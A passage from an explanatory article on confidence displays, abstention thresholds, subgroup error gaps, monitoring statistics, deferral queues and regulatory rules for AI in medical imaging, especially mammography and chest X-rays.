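Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they also beat the AI's own accuracy of 80%. The team had chosen the cases so that the AI was overconfident in four of its eight errors. People who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases rejected the other four errors more often than people who saw only its answer, but they also followed the overconfident errors more often. A confidence display could therefore raise average accuracy in a hospital while making its worst errors more likely, if the model reports high confidence in those cases.

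*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article by largely the same team, recommends showing doctors the AI's accuracy on similar cases and calls this especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support preferring it to a plain confidence score, which had a slightly higher average, and the two displays didn't differ significantly when the AI was wrong but confident. The participants weren't doctors, and they learned after every guess whether they had been right, which rarely happens in a clinic.

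Experiments on prediction sets have also had mixed results. In a preregistered trial published in 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is unsure, than with sets of a fixed size and the same coverage. In another experiment that year, Dongping Zhang and colleagues found that for easy images, conformal sets were no better than showing the model's top answer, and sometimes worse. The sets, especially small ones, had some advantage for unfamiliar images.

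### Widening gaps between groups

Erik Jones and colleagues showed in 2021, on five collections of images and text, that abstention can lower the average error rate while widening the gap between groups. It can even make one group worse off, as in this invented example:

| | Patients | Errors if all get an answer | Patients answered | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 90 (10%) | 720 | 18 (2.5%) |
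| Smaller group | 100 | 40 (40%) | 80 | 35 (44%) |
| All | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 800 | 53 (6.6%) |

Abstention halves the overall error rate, but the smaller group's rate rises. This can happen when a model relies on a clue that works for most patients, such as a medical device visible on the film. When the clue is misleading, the model is confidently wrong and doesn't abstain. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate in every group before abstaining, abstention helped every group. A hospital should therefore try to reduce differences in accuracy between groups before it sets a threshold.

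Deferral can also help one group more than another. In one test by Palomba and colleagues on chest X-rays, deferring 20% of the films raised accuracy on those films by 21 percentage points. The gain was 26 points for male patients but smaller for female patients, and that smaller gain could have been due to chance. Without a direct test of the difference between the two groups, these results don't support Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral benefited only the men.

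For each group, a hospital should measure the acceptance rate, the error rate among answered cases, and the errors and waiting times among deferred cases. It also needs a rule for when to act. Suppose the limit is a 5% error rate and the model answers 60 cases from a group each month. If the true rate is 5%, seven or more errors will occur in only about 3% of months, so seven errors are a good reason to pause the model for that group. But over a year of monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%. The hospital must decide whether to tolerate that or wait for more cases.

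### Thresholds that stop holding

A fixed threshold can stop working after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography model. The older version gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. A rule that sends every mammogram with a score of 10 to two readers would therefore select different women after the update. The software in PRAIM was updated ten times during the study, and three of those updates changed the AI models.

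Results also depend on the equipment. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a strategy in which radiologists skip low-risk examinations. The strategy increased both cancer detection and recalls on standard digital mammograms but changed neither on tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image.

The acceptance rate is the easiest warning sign to track, because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. If a model should keep 80% of 1,000 films a week, and only chance moves the rate, it will fall between about 77.5% and 82.5% in 95% of weeks. A week at 73% calls for an investigation. But a model can become overconfident under distribution shift and keep cases it should defer, so a stable rate isn't proof of safety.

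The hospital therefore also needs to check some of the answers. Suppose it sends a radiologist a random 5% of the 800 kept films each week, or 520 films a quarter. At the expected error rate of 3%, the radiologist should find about 16 errors. If the rate has doubled, there should be about 31. A rule that halts the model at 24 errors would catch the doubling more than 90% of the time, with about a 3% chance of a false alarm in a normal quarter.

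Severe errors need their own rule because a small sample will rarely include one. Suppose the hospital accepts one severe error per 10,000 kept cases and the model keeps 4,000 cases a month. Even if the model meets that limit, two or more severe errors will occur by chance in about 6% of months, and three or more in fewer than 1%. A risk-averse hospital might pause the model after the second severe error in a month, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than another severe error. Hullman and colleagues point out that a decision can be right given the evidence and still turn out badly, so after a single bad outcome the hospital should review the case but not automatically pause the model.

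Trials can also plan such checks in advance. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim safety analysis in MASAI covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, so there was no sign that the AI was causing them to miss cancers.

### Queues that overload staff

A small increase in deferrals can cause a large increase in waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and take varying times to read, the average time from arrival to diagnosis is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). If a radiologist can read 25 deferred films a day, the average is a fifth of a day when 20 arrive daily and a full day when 24 do. If 25 or more arrive, the queue keeps growing.

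Deferrals are most likely to increase when the model's other answers are least reliable, because a new scanner or an outbreak of an unfamiliar disease makes the model uncertain about many patients at once. As the queue grows, delays also make deferring more harmful, so a threshold chosen for an empty queue is wrong when the queue is full.

Staff may then be tempted to lower the confidence threshold so that the model keeps more cases. This shortens the queue but accepts more errors, so someone responsible for those errors should explicitly decide whether to do it. It is safer to bring in more readers, or to start with the cases where reading is expected to help most and return to the ordinary process if that isn't enough.

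The hospital should track the number of deferred cases, the longest waits and the radiologist's error rate on busy days. It should set a limit on each patient's wait, such as one hour for a suspected stroke, because the average can be acceptable even when a few patients wait dangerously long. If more than a set share of patients exceed the limit, the hospital should stop deferring to that queue and use its backup.

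### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside body. Three of its articles bear directly on abstention and deferral:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It also requires that the people in charge can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.
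- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

None of the three sets a numerical error limit or requires a model to report its uncertainty on each case. A system that never abstains could comply. A system whose abstention notices lead doctors to miss treatments could also comply, unless the manufacturer tests for that.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these articles apply to uses such as credit scoring from August 2, 2026, and to products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so a hospital planning a purchase should check which dates are in force.

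Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is not binding. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and for subgroups of patients, and discusses monitoring after release. Principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021 call for testing the human and the AI as a team, which a test on stored cases can't do.

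The FDA can also approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes future changes to its software and the tests each must pass. A plan could cover adjustments to an abstention threshold, for example after a hospital replaces its scanners. The manufacturer could then make the adjustment without a new application if the updated system passes those tests.
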